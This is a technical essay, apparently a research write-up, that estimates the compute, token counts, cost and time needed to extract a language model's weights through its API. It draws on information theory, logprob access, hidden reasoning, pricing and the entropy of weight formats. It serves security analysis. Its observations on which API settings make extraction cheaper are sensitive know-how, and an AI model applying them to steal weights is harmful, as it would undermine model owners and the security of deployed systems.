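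### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

After pre-training, many developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning or its use of tools. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This takes compute but normally adds no weights. *LLMs4All* (2025) lists 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for both DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built from it, DeepSeek-R1.

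If stages after pre-training make up a fraction s of all training compute, the extraction ratio is (1 − s) times its value for pre-training alone. For example, the ratio halves if reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating answers, updating the model and scoring the answers. Excluding scoring, each token takes about a third more compute than a pre-training token, because the model generates it as well as training on it. Reinforcement learning would have to generate and train on about 11 trillion tokens to halve DeepSeek-V3's ratio.

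K2-Horizon's largest model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on 1.9 trillion in an intermediate stage and on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. Counting the two later stages lowers the extraction ratio from 0.134 to 0.117. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, but this can't be converted directly into a share of compute, because the developers trained separate copies of the model for five kinds of task, some of them in parallel. They then merged the copies, and a thief needs only the merged weights. *K2-Horizon* states that pre-training accounts for most of the compute, so the ratio must stay above 0.067, half of 0.134, when all the later stages are counted.

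Studies differ on how large the share should be. Experiments with small models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which analyzes a much simpler network mathematically, finds that the best share rises and then falls. In that model, pre-training gets the largest share of the three stages, so the later stages could reduce the extraction ratio by a factor of three at most.

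### Could overtrained weights hold more information?

However, training on more data might pack more information into each weight. The attacker would then have more to learn, and b would rise along with r. This could happen to some extent, since weights with regular patterns can be described in fewer bits than they occupy, and longer training might remove some of those patterns.

But b can't exceed the number of bits the server uses to store each weight, and the calculations above already use 16. The K2-Horizon files take up about 16 bits per weight for all six models, although r ranges from 40 to 4,700. If overtrained weights are harder to compress, the ratios calculated above are too high for the compute-optimal models, and the real gap between the two kinds of model is smaller. If Chinchilla's weights could be described in 4 bits each and Llama 3 8B's needed all 16, Llama's extraction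 ratio would still be 23 times lower than Chinchilla's, instead of 94.

Some developers are also lowering the cap by storing weights in fewer bits. DeepSeek-V4 stores its routed experts at 4 bits per weight, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that most of the smaller version's other weights use 8 bits. Routed experts make up about 97% of the weights in both versions, based on the layer sizes DeepSeek gives, so b is only a little over 4. This reduces the extraction ratio from 0.26 to about 0.07 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 0.047 to about 0.012 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

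## An API that returns only text

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that each visible token gives the attacker one bit about the weights. When an API returns only text, a token can give much less, especially late in an attack, when the attacker already predicts the model well. The server may also process many tokens the customer never sees. The extraction ratio, b/(3rRf), rises as the information per visible token (R) or the visible fraction of processed tokens (f) falls.

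### What one token tells the attacker

Suppose an attacker has narrowed the search to two equally likely candidate models and asks a question whose only possible answers are "yes" and "no". Candidate A outputs "yes" 90% of the time, and candidate B does so 10% of the time. The attacker expects "yes" with a probability of 50%, so the answer resolves one bit of uncertainty. Random sampling accounts for 0.47 bits of that uncertainty, which would remain even if the attacker knew the weights. The attacker learns the other 0.53 bits about which model is behind the API.

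If candidate A answered "yes" 60% of the time and candidate B 40%, the attacker would learn only 0.03 bits from one answer. If both answered "yes" half the time, the attacker would learn nothing, although the answer would still take one bit to write down.

In general,

R = H(attacker's prediction) − average H(model's own distribution),

where H is the entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record a draw. The average is over the models the attacker still considers possible. This difference is the mutual information between the token and the weights.

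Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use the same quantity to study attacks on language models. They treat a reply as a function of the prompt, a hidden target and some internal randomness that has nothing to do with the target. If there are K possible targets, all equally likely, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of failure, the number of queries is at least

((1 − ε) log2 K − 1) / (bits leaked per query).

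If the target is the weights, K is 2^(bN). With ε = 1%, this gives 99% of the counting bound, bN/R, where R now excludes sampling noise.

The derivation assumes that n replies leak n times as much as one, which is the most that independent draws from the same model can leak. The formula therefore gives a minimum number of queries, and the true number can be much higher if R falls during the attack.

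### Deterministic decoding

Some APIs let the customer set a temperature, T, which divides the logits before the softmax. Lowering it makes the most likely token more likely, and at zero the server always picks the token with the highest logit. This removes sampling noise, so the attacker is uncertain about the next token only because the weights are unknown. With a vocabulary of 100,000, R could be as high as 16.6 bits if the remaining candidates' outputs were spread evenly over the vocabulary. A prompt that splits the candidates evenly between two tokens gives one bit.

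*Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design* (Paninski, 2005) analyses a simple case in which an experimenter wants to find the weakest stimulus a person can detect, and the person answers only "yes" or "no". If the answers are perfectly consistent, the experimenter can test the middle of the remaining range each time and halve it with every answer. Finding the threshold to 16 bits of precision then takes 16 questions. If the answers are noisy near the threshold, the error shrinks only as 1/√n after n questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

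Temperature connects the two cases for a language model. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits that differ by g, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The server picks the leading token with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

The Fisher information, which measures how much one draw reveals about g, is p(1 − p)/T². For a near-tie it is about 1/(4T²), so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes each draw about 100 times as informative, as long as g is well below 0.1. If g is much larger than T, almost every draw gives the same token and the attacker learns little more.

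To get a full bit of information from a deterministic text output, an attacker needs a prompt on which the remaining candidates for the weights produce different text. Such prompts become harder to find as the attack proceeds. A prompt consists of whole tokens, so the attacker can't adjust it continuously until two tokens' scores tie. If the attacker doesn't select the prompts, the chance of hitting a close enough tie falls in proportion to the remaining error, and each further bit of precision takes about twice as many prompts. A logit-bias setting, which lets customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token, would let the attacker create ties at will. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers no longer offer one.

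A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that logits often fluctuate between identical requests, because other requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic and the requests may run on different hardware. These fluctuations are most likely to change the output when two tokens are nearly tied, which is when a deterministic answer would be most useful to the attacker.

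### Sampled text and the fourfold rule

With ordinary sampling, R also equals the expected divergence between the model's distribution and the attacker's current prediction. This is the average number of extra bits per token needed to encode the model's output using the attacker's prediction instead of the model's own distribution. In the yes-or-no example, it is 0.53 bits for either candidate. As the attacker's prediction improves, the divergence falls, and the attacker learns less from the next token.

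Clarke and Barron (1990) showed in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* that, for a model with d parameters and n independent samples, the total divergence approaches (d/2) log n plus a constant. *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* connects such totals to learning by showing that a Bayesian predictor's average cumulative loss equals the mutual information between the parameters and the observations. An attacker who sees n tokens from a language model with N weights would therefore learn roughly (N/2) log2 n bits, plus a constant.

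*Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) outlines a geometric explanation of the formula. With n samples, one parameter can usually be estimated to within about 1/√n. For N parameters, the plausible values therefore fill a small cube with sides of about 1/√n and a volume of about n^(−N/2). The attacker must find which of roughly n^(N/2) such cubes contains the true weights, and the logarithm of that number is (N/2) log2 n.

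After n tokens, the attacker knows ½ log2 n bits per weight, plus a constant, so each extra bit per weight requires four times as many tokens. Going from 8 bits per weight to 16 therefore multiplies the number of tokens by 4^8, or about 66,000. If R were constant, it would only double the number.

Differentiating the same formula shows that, after n tokens, the next one gives about 0.72N/n bits, whatever the constant is. At one bit per token, an attacker would have all 16 bits of every weight after 16 tokens per weight. But under the formula, the rate by that point is 0.045 bits per token, well below the 0.27 at which extraction and training take the same compute for a model with r = 20.

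The number of tokens needed to learn 16 bits of each weight depends on the constant, which nobody has measured for a large language model. The table assumes that the attacker learns the first 4 bits of each weight at one bit per token and that the fourfold rule applies after that. It also assumes that prompts are short and every output token is visible.

| Bits known per weight | Tokens needed per weight | Extraction ratio, r = 20 | Extraction ratio, r = 1,875 | Ratio at a constant one bit per token, r = 20 |
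|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.0007 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.1 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 17 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 260,000 | 4,400 | 47 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 67 million | 1.1 million | 12,000 | 0.27 |

Even if the first 8 bits of each weight arrived at one bit per token, recovering all 16 would take about 8,700 times the training compute for r = 20 and 93 times for r = 1,875. This is the main challenge to the earlier estimates, which assume a constant rate. With sampled text, the forward passes alone could take far more compute than training, even for a heavily overtrained model.

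Better-chosen prompts would not remove the fourfold rule. Paninski proved that, in smooth, noisy models, choosing each query to be as informative as possible improves the constant, but the variance of the estimate still falls as 1/n. The dependence between tokens in a reply does not help either. Clarke and Barron assumed independent samples, but Lattimore and Hutter proved a bound with the same (d/2) ln n growth for dependent data, under mild technical conditions. They also applied their results to cases where the inputs follow no fixed distribution.

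The storage format matters because the formula treats each weight as a continuous number, while stored weights lie on a finite grid. Lattimore and Hutter point out that for a countable set of possible models, the total divergence can't exceed the logarithm of one over the true model's prior probability. If all settings of N weights at b bits each are equally likely, that limit is bN bits. Once the attacker's error is much smaller than the grid spacing, the attacker knows the exact values.

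Storing weights in fewer bits could therefore help an attacker far more than the constant-rate calculation suggests. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the compute needed for extraction by a factor of four in that calculation, but by a factor of 17 million in the table, because the attacker no longer has to learn the bits that take the most tokens. By this estimate, DeepSeek-V4's experts, which are stored at 4 bits per weight, would be much easier to extract than 16-bit experts.

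The low rate late in the attack also means the attacker's predictions are already good. After 60 tokens per weight, the forward passes have taken as much compute as Chinchilla's training. By Clarke and Barron's formula, an ideal attacker's predictions would then differ from the model's by an average of only 0.012 bits per token on the kinds of prompts used in the attack. The remaining bits of each weight are hard to learn because they hardly affect the output. An attacker who only wants a model that behaves almost the same can stop long before recovering all 16 bits.

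### Why the rule is only heuristic for neural networks

Clarke and Barron's result applies to regular models, in which different parameters always give different distributions and every small change to the parameters has a measurable effect on the output. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) states that the classical theory therefore doesn't apply to them. The result also assumes that the number of samples grows without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed, but an attacker on a budget may have only a few tokens per weight.

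Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient, λ. The volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. λ is d/2 in a regular model and smaller in a singular one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a case where all the parameter settings along a curve compute the same function. The attacker has no reason to find out which of them the original model uses.

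The total information from n samples then grows as λ log n, apart from smaller terms. If λ is much smaller than N/2, an attacker learns fewer bits from the same text but also needs fewer to match the model's behaviour. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the average remaining error in predicting the next token is about λ/n. Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes fewer tokens than the regular formula predicts, but the exact weights may be harder or impossible to recover.

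Lattimore and Hutter consider a related case, in which the output changes so little near the true parameters that the second derivative of the divergence is zero. If the first nonzero derivative is the fourth, the total grows as (d/4) ln n, and each further bit per parameter takes 16 times as many samples. Degeneracy can therefore make exact extraction harder even though it makes close imitation easier.

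Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between λ and precision on open language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated λ, which suggests that λ is related to how many bits a network needs. But their estimates depend on the settings of the estimation procedure, and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so the table above can't yet be replaced with one based on λ.

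### What probabilities add

An API that returned every logit would reveal far more than one that returns only text. The last layer computes all the logits from h values, where h is the model's width (its hidden dimension), so one forward pass would give up to h independent numbers. With h = 8,192 and 16 bits per number, R could be as high as 131,000 bits. At that rate, an attacker would need 8.5 million passes to collect as many bits as Chinchilla's weights contain, and the extraction ratio would be 0.000002. Like the other counting bounds, this bound leaves out repeated information and the work of solving for the weights.

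Chauvin and colleagues measured how much even a few logprobs can reveal. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights or setting some weights to zero. They tried to tell the altered models from the originals.

Sampling can hide much of the information about a model's weights. In one experiment on detecting changes to a model, a test that compared about 20,000 tokens of sampled text scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test that used logprobs from only 20 output tokens scored 0.92. The text test reliably detected zeroed weights only when half of the weights had been set to zero, while the logprob test could do so with about one in a thousand. A better test might get more out of the text, and detecting a change is much easier than recovering the weights.

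Logprobs contain noise too. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks, and the returned logprobs fluctuated around their averages. An attacker who needs precision finer than this noise can average repeated answers, but if the fluctuations are independent, halving the error takes four times as many requests.

Known methods can need far more tokens than the counting bound. The NightVision attack by Ellis and colleagues estimates a model's hidden dimension using only the logprob of the token the model picks. It samples many times from unusual prompts until the same set of tokens has appeared under enough of them. Across 32 open models, its estimates were off by 23% on average. A reasonable estimate typically took about 4 × 10^11 tokens, including prompts, which is more than a third of the counting bound for all of Chinchilla's weights at one bit per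 token.

### Fewer than one visible token per pass

Most of the 4 × 10^11 tokens in the NightVision attack were input. At the largest budget, each request used about 40 tokens and returned one, so f was about 0.025. The server has to process bN/(Rf) positions to produce the bN/R visible tokens that the counting bound requires, so the extraction ratio is b/(3rRf) instead of b/(3rR).

Setting the ratio equal to 1 gives the break-even fraction, f = b/(3rR). At 16 bits per weight and a constant one bit per token, this is 0.27 for a compute-optimal model (r = 20), so an attacker has to see more than about a quarter of the positions for the forward passes to take less compute than training. For Llama 3 8B, where r = 1,875, seeing one position in 350 is enough.

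| What the server does | f | Extraction ratio, r = 20 | Extraction ratio, r = 1,875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, long visible reply | about 1 | 0.27 | 0.0028 |
| Writes eight replies to a short prompt and returns one | 0.125 | 2.1 | 0.023 |
| 900-token prompt, 100-token reply | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.028 |
| 100-token prompt, 4,700 hidden reasoning tokens, 200 visible | 0.04 | 6.7 | 0.07 |
| 1,000-token prompt, one-bit label | 0.001 | 267 | 2.8 |

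These ratios keep R at one bit per visible token, so they don't include its decline during the attack. Hidden reasoning can also lower R, because the visible answer depends on random draws in the reasoning that the attacker doesn't know. Two answers to the same prompt may differ because the reasoning behind them differed, and this adds to the noise that hides the weights.

The last row describes a classifier that reads 1,000 tokens and returns a single label, such as "spam" or "not spam". At one bit per answer, extracting a model of Chinchilla's size would take 1.1 trillion queries and 267 times its training compute. Even for a model as overtrained as Llama 3 8B, extraction would take 2.8 times the training compute. A two-way label gives at most one bit, and only when the attacker considers both labels equally likely. If the attacker is 99% sure of the label beforehand, the answer gives at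 most 0.08 bits, and the ratios rise to about 3,300 for the Chinchilla-sized model and 35 for Llama 3 8B.

An attacker who controls the input can avoid much of this penalty by sending short texts. A 10-token text reduces the classifier's ratio to 2.7 for r = 20 and to 0.028 for r = 1,875, provided the service doesn't add long instructions.

Prompt caching helps in a similar way when many requests begin with the same text. The server keeps its intermediate results for the shared beginning and processes only what follows. If 990 of the classifier's 1,000 tokens are fixed instructions, the server processes only 10 new tokens per query after the first. The ratios are then about the same as for a 10-token message, although each new token still takes some extra computing to look back at the saved results. To benefit from caching, the attacker has to send prompts that differ only at the end, and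 these may reveal less about the weights than more varied prompts would.

Speculative decoding, another common way to speed up a model, doesn't have this effect. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one parallel step. For example, if the draft model proposes four tokens and the large model accepts three, it replaces the fourth and the step produces four tokens. This is faster than four separate steps because the server fetches the weights from memory only once. But the large model has processed five positions, the last token of the existing text and the four guesses, so the compute per visible token is slightly higher. Tokens per step is therefore the wrong measure of the attacker's compute.

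### What current APIs return

The APIs for the most capable models tend to return the least information. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text as the only output of the company's strongest available model, with reasoning effort ranging from "low" to "max". The page lists no setting that turns reasoning off, although OpenAI's general API reference includes "none" among the values for its reasoning models. The reference also includes an option for a summary of the reasoning. A summary is normally much shorter than the reasoning, so most of the positions would stay hidden even if the customer asked for one.

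Users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an API error message about the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to AI providers, says Astra behaves like those models, so it probably doesn't return logprobs either. LiteLLM also says Astra takes no temperature setting while reasoning is on, which would prevent an attacker from asking for deterministic text in that mode.

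Other APIs still document an option to return probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists settings for up to 20 logprobs per token at OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and for Moonshot's Kimi models when Cloudflare hosts them. It cautions that some of DeepSeek's reasoning models may restrict the option. Access can depend on the service as well as the model. In January 2026, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini API didn't return logprobs, while Google's Vertex AI service did.

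Even when an API documents an option, a particular model may not accept it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested closed models in July 2026 and found that only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned the most likely first tokens with their logprobs. The others either rejected the request or answered without usable probabilities. According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial APIs return only the chosen token's logprob.

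APIs for open models return more information. Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs per token. These included endpoints for all the available models from xAI and the GPT-4.1 series, but also for many open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download.

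## A hosted trillion-parameter model: traffic and price

A model's owner trains it once but runs inference, the work of answering users, for as long as the model is in service. The LessWrong comment that made the compute-optimal argument also concluded that stealing a model takes far less compute than all of the model's inference. Whether that is true depends on how heavily people use the model and how far its owner overtrained it.

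### Extraction as a share of lifetime inference

Suppose a model's lifetime inference takes as much compute as its training, 6ND FLOP. At 2N FLOP per position, the model processes 3D tokens over its lifetime. An attacker needs it to process bN/(Rf) tokens. Dividing this by 3D, or 3rN, gives b/(3rRf), which equals the extraction ratio. The result is the same for a mixture-of-experts model. If lifetime inference takes k times as much compute as training, the attacker's share is b/(3rRfk).

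With k = 1, 16-bit weights, one bit per token and almost every token visible, extracting Llama 3 8B takes 0.28% of its lifetime inference. The comment's conclusion clearly holds for a model this overtrained. For a compute-optimal model, the share is 27%, which is less than total inference but not far less.

The comparison looks worse for the attacker if it counts visible output instead of compute. A compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would process 60 trillion tokens in its lifetime if k = 1. If a tenth of those were visible output, all its customers together would see 6 trillion tokens, and the attacker needs 16 trillion. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that a developer's best model may write only about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters. For this model that would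 be 1 trillion tokens, a sixteenth of what the attacker needs.

### How much inference models do

AI companies disclose spending more often than FLOP, so the evidence on k is mostly in dollars. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $1.8 billion for inference, $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, which makes inference 31% of the total. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for training, which makes inference 40% of the two combined.

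The best figures for 2026 come from the prospectus Anthropic filed before its planned stock-market listing. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of that, and serving free users took up to another 7%. At least $5.9 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

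These figures give a k of about a half only if the cost of training covers everything a company spends on developing models, including experiments and models it never releases. The extraction ratio counts only the final training run, which produces the weights the attacker wants. According to AIgazine's summary of Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development, of which about $400 million went to the final run of GPT-4.5 and $80 million to those of other models. OpenAI's inference spending in 2024 was therefore nearly four times the cost of its final runs. Epoch AI also found that final runs account for a minority of research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers.

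The gap was probably wider for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference compute while GPT-5 was its flagship model, from August to December 2025. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so k may have been 10 or more. This estimate of k is rough because the $4 billion also covers other models OpenAI was serving, and a dollar may not buy the same number of FLOP for inference as for training.

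If k is between 4 and 10, extracting a compute-optimal model at a constant one bit per token takes 3% to 7% of its lifetime inference, so the comment's conclusion still looks reasonable. A developer who expects that much use also has good reason to overtrain the model, which lowers the percentage further.

The assumption of a constant rate is the weak point. If each further bit per weight takes four times as many tokens, as in the fourfold rule for sampled text, an attacker could use 17 times a compute-optimal model's training compute and learn only 8 bits of each weight. That much compute is two to four times the model's lifetime inference compute, even with k between 4 and 10.

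### What the tokens would cost

A model with 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At one bit per token, the attacker needs 16 trillion output tokens. At 17 bits, about the most that a token of text can carry, 940 billion would be enough.

OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives recent prices for a service that is faster and more expensive than the standard one. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of the models offered, so the table applies each price to the same hypothetical model. The table leaves out the charge for prompts and assumes the customer sees every output token.

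| Price taken from | Price per million output tokens | Bill at 1 bit per token | Bill at 17 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $1 | $16 million | $0.9 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $10 | $160 million | $9.4 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $20 | $320 million | $19 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $80 | $1.28 billion | $75 million |

One published estimate is much lower because of an error in units. A forum comment estimates that extracting a 1-terabyte model would take 57 billion tokens and cost $1.4 million, assuming 17.6 bits per token and $25 per million tokens. The calculation divides the model's size in bytes, not bits, by the bits per token. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the correct figures are about 450 billion tokens and $11 million.

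At the GPT-6.2 Sol price and one bit per token, the bill is 80% of the $400 million estimated for GPT-4.5's final training run. At the same price and 17 bits per token, it is about 5% of that estimate. At the GPT-6.2 Astra price and one bit per token, it is more than three times the estimate.

Newer flagship models may have cost much more to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the cost of final training runs had grown threefold a year since GPT-4.5's release in early 2025, a final run in late 2026 would cost over $2 billion. That extrapolation is weak, since GPT-5's final run cost less than GPT-4.5's, but it shows that a bill of $320 million could be anywhere from most of the cost of a frontier training run to a small part of it.

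A company training its own model would also have to pay for at least some of the experiments that precede the final run. The $320 million bill is about 5% of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in six months.

All these bills assume a constant rate. Under the previous section's assumptions about sampled text, learning 8 bits of each weight would take about 1,000 trillion tokens, which would cost $20 billion at the GPT-6.2 Sol price. Learning all 16 bits would cost more than $1 quadrillion.

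### Why the bill doesn't follow the compute

The attacker pays the provider's price, and the provider sets that price with a margin. The attacker's bill, as a fraction of what the final training run cost the owner, is

extraction ratio × (price per FLOP of inference / cost per FLOP of training).

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the second factor. In the first half of 2025, the company took in $1.16 billion and spent $1.02 billion on serving customers, so revenue was 1.1 times that cost. A year later, revenue was $16.29 billion and the cost of serving was $2.38 billion, a ratio of 6.8.

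Extracting a compute-optimal model at one bit per token takes 27% as much compute as training it. If a FLOP costs the same in training and inference, and API customers pay the average markup, extraction would have cost 0.3 times as much as the final training run in 2025 and 1.8 times as much in 2026. An attack can therefore cost more than training even though it uses less compute. For Llama 3 8B, the same markup would raise the cost of extraction to only 2% of the training cost.

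The real markup on an attack could be quite different, because Anthropic's revenue includes subscriptions as well as API sales, and because a FLOP of generation usually takes more hardware time than a FLOP of training.

The provider's costs also vary with how it buys compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year ones. The short-term commitments cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the $9.9 billion total for compute and infrastructure given in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The same forward pass can therefore cost the company more or less depending on which contract supplies the chips, while the customer pays the same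 list price.

Prices also change from one model to the next. In Fast mode, a million output tokens cost $40 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $20 for GPT-6 Sol. If both had 1 trillion parameters, extracting GPT-6 Sol would cost half as much, although the attacker would have to learn the same number of bits.

A prompt token takes about as much compute as a reply token, but the server can process a whole prompt in parallel. OpenAI charges $4 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, a fifth of the output price, or $0.20 if the server has saved the results for the prompt from an earlier request. OpenAI bills hidden reasoning tokens as output, at the full price.

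The table shows how this affects the cost of extracting the trillion-parameter model at one bit per visible token.

| Exchange | Tokens processed per visible token | Price per million visible tokens | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, long visible reply | about 1 | $20 | $320 million |
| 900-token prompt, 100-token reply | 10 | $56 | $900 million |
| The same, with the prompt already saved | about 1 | $22 | $350 million |
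| 100-token prompt, 4,700 hidden tokens, 200 visible | 25 | $492 | $7.9 billion |

A long new prompt multiplies the compute by ten but the bill by less than three. Hidden reasoning multiplies both by about 25, so an attacker who can't turn it off would pay billions of dollars even if every visible token yielded one bit.

Reasoning models can also cost more per token. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor and cost 150 times as much on reasoning tasks, according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total*.

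### How long it would take

A buyer who can afford the tokens can't always get them quickly. At 80 tokens per second, the speed OpenAI promises for GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode, a single stream of text would take about 6,300 years to produce 16 trillion tokens. Finishing in a year would require about 6,300 simultaneous streams, or 30 million tokens per minute.

Providers limit how many tokens each customer can use per minute. If a customer's use of Fast mode rises too quickly, OpenAI may also send the extra requests to its slower standard service. Large customers can buy more capacity in advance. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* describes a plan that sells them a set number of tokens per minute from one fixed version of a model, for at least 30 days. But a provider may not have the capacity to sell. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models consistently exceeds its available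 compute.

The attack only works on a fixed version of the model, because answers from two different sets of weights can't be combined to reconstruct either set. OpenAI's Fast mode price list still includes a May 2024 version of GPT-4o alongside the GPT-6.2 models, so an attacker could have more than two years to work on the same weights.

Sixteen trillion tokens is small compared with a large provider's total traffic. Google processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens per month across its consumer and developer products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The Decoder put the total at 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025. Google's API alone handled 22 billion tokens per minute by July 2026, as DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi* reported. OpenAI's API handled 6 billion per minute in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI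 Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*.

A single customer is a better comparison for an attacker. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive says the company's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion tokens per month, and that someone outside the company uses more.

| Traffic | Time to reach 16 trillion tokens | Time to reach 940 billion tokens |
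|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 3.6 hours | 13 minutes |
| Google's API, July 2026 | 12 hours | 43 minutes |
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 44 hours | 2.6 hours |
| OpenAI's heaviest internal user | 13 years | 9 months |

The company totals overstate how fast an attacker could extract a model's weights, because they cover many models. The Decoder also cautions that they mainly measure computing effort, not use. Many of the tokens are prompts or hidden reasoning, which give an attacker no output to study. At one bit per token, extracting the weights within a year would take 1.3 trillion visible tokens a month from one model, or 13 times the total consumption of OpenAI's heaviest internal user. At 17 bits per token, it would take 78 billion a month, which is less than that user consumes.

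## An attacker who already knows something about the weights

So far, b has been the number of bits the server uses to store each weight, which suits an attacker who starts with no information at all. Most attackers would know something. Open models show what weights usually look like, and the target may itself be a modified version of a model that anyone can download. To include this knowledge, define b as the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the weights, divided by their number:

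b = H(weights | what the attacker knows) / N,

where H is again the entropy, taken over the candidates the attacker still considers possible. If all 2^(16N) settings are equally likely, b is 16. An attacker who knows half the weights exactly and nothing about the rest has b = 8. The counting bound still holds on average, so the extraction ratio, b/(3rRf), falls in proportion to b, provided that R stays the same.

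### Storage format and entropy

A lower-precision format reduces b, as it does for DeepSeek-V4, but weights can also have less entropy than their format has room for.

Most recent models use the bfloat16 format, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The exponent places the weight between two powers of two, and the mantissa locates it within that interval. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that signs and mantissas are close to random, but only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and the exponent's entropy is about 2.6 bits instead of 8. The total entropy is therefore about 1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits per weight. *ZipServ* (2026) found almost the same exponent entropy, 2.57 to 2.74 bits, and seven exponents covered more than 95% of the weights.

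Trained weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so most are within a few powers of two of each other in size. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) calculates that the exponents of bell-curve weights should have an entropy between 1.6 and 2.67 bits. An attacker can therefore assume most of this pattern without seeing the target model.

Zhang and colleagues built a compressed format, DFloat11, which gives common exponents short codes and leaves every weight unchanged. DFloat11 used 10.87 to 11.49 bits per weight across 15 models. With b = 11 bits per weight, the extraction ratio for a compute-optimal model at one bit per token falls from 0.27 to 0.18.

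Their measurements also suggest that overtrained weights hold little extra information. Llama 3 8B, trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, compresses to 11.22 bits per weight, and Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 39, compresses to 10.87. The method doesn't compress the input token table, which makes up more of the smaller model, and this probably explains much of the small difference. So the gap in extraction ratio between compute-optimal and overtrained models looks real, at least by this measure.

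*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurement to other formats by counting how often each value occurs in each weight matrix. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) compressed weights in an 8-bit floating-point format to 55–70% of their original size. The table's extraction ratios are for one bit per token and r = 20. They would be 94 times lower for Llama 3 8B, which has an r of 1,875.

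| Format | Bits stored per weight | Bits after removing redundancy | Ratio from stored bits | Ratio after removing redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 16 | 10–12 | 0.27 | 0.17–0.20 |
| 8-bit floating point | 8 | 4.4–5.6 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.09 |
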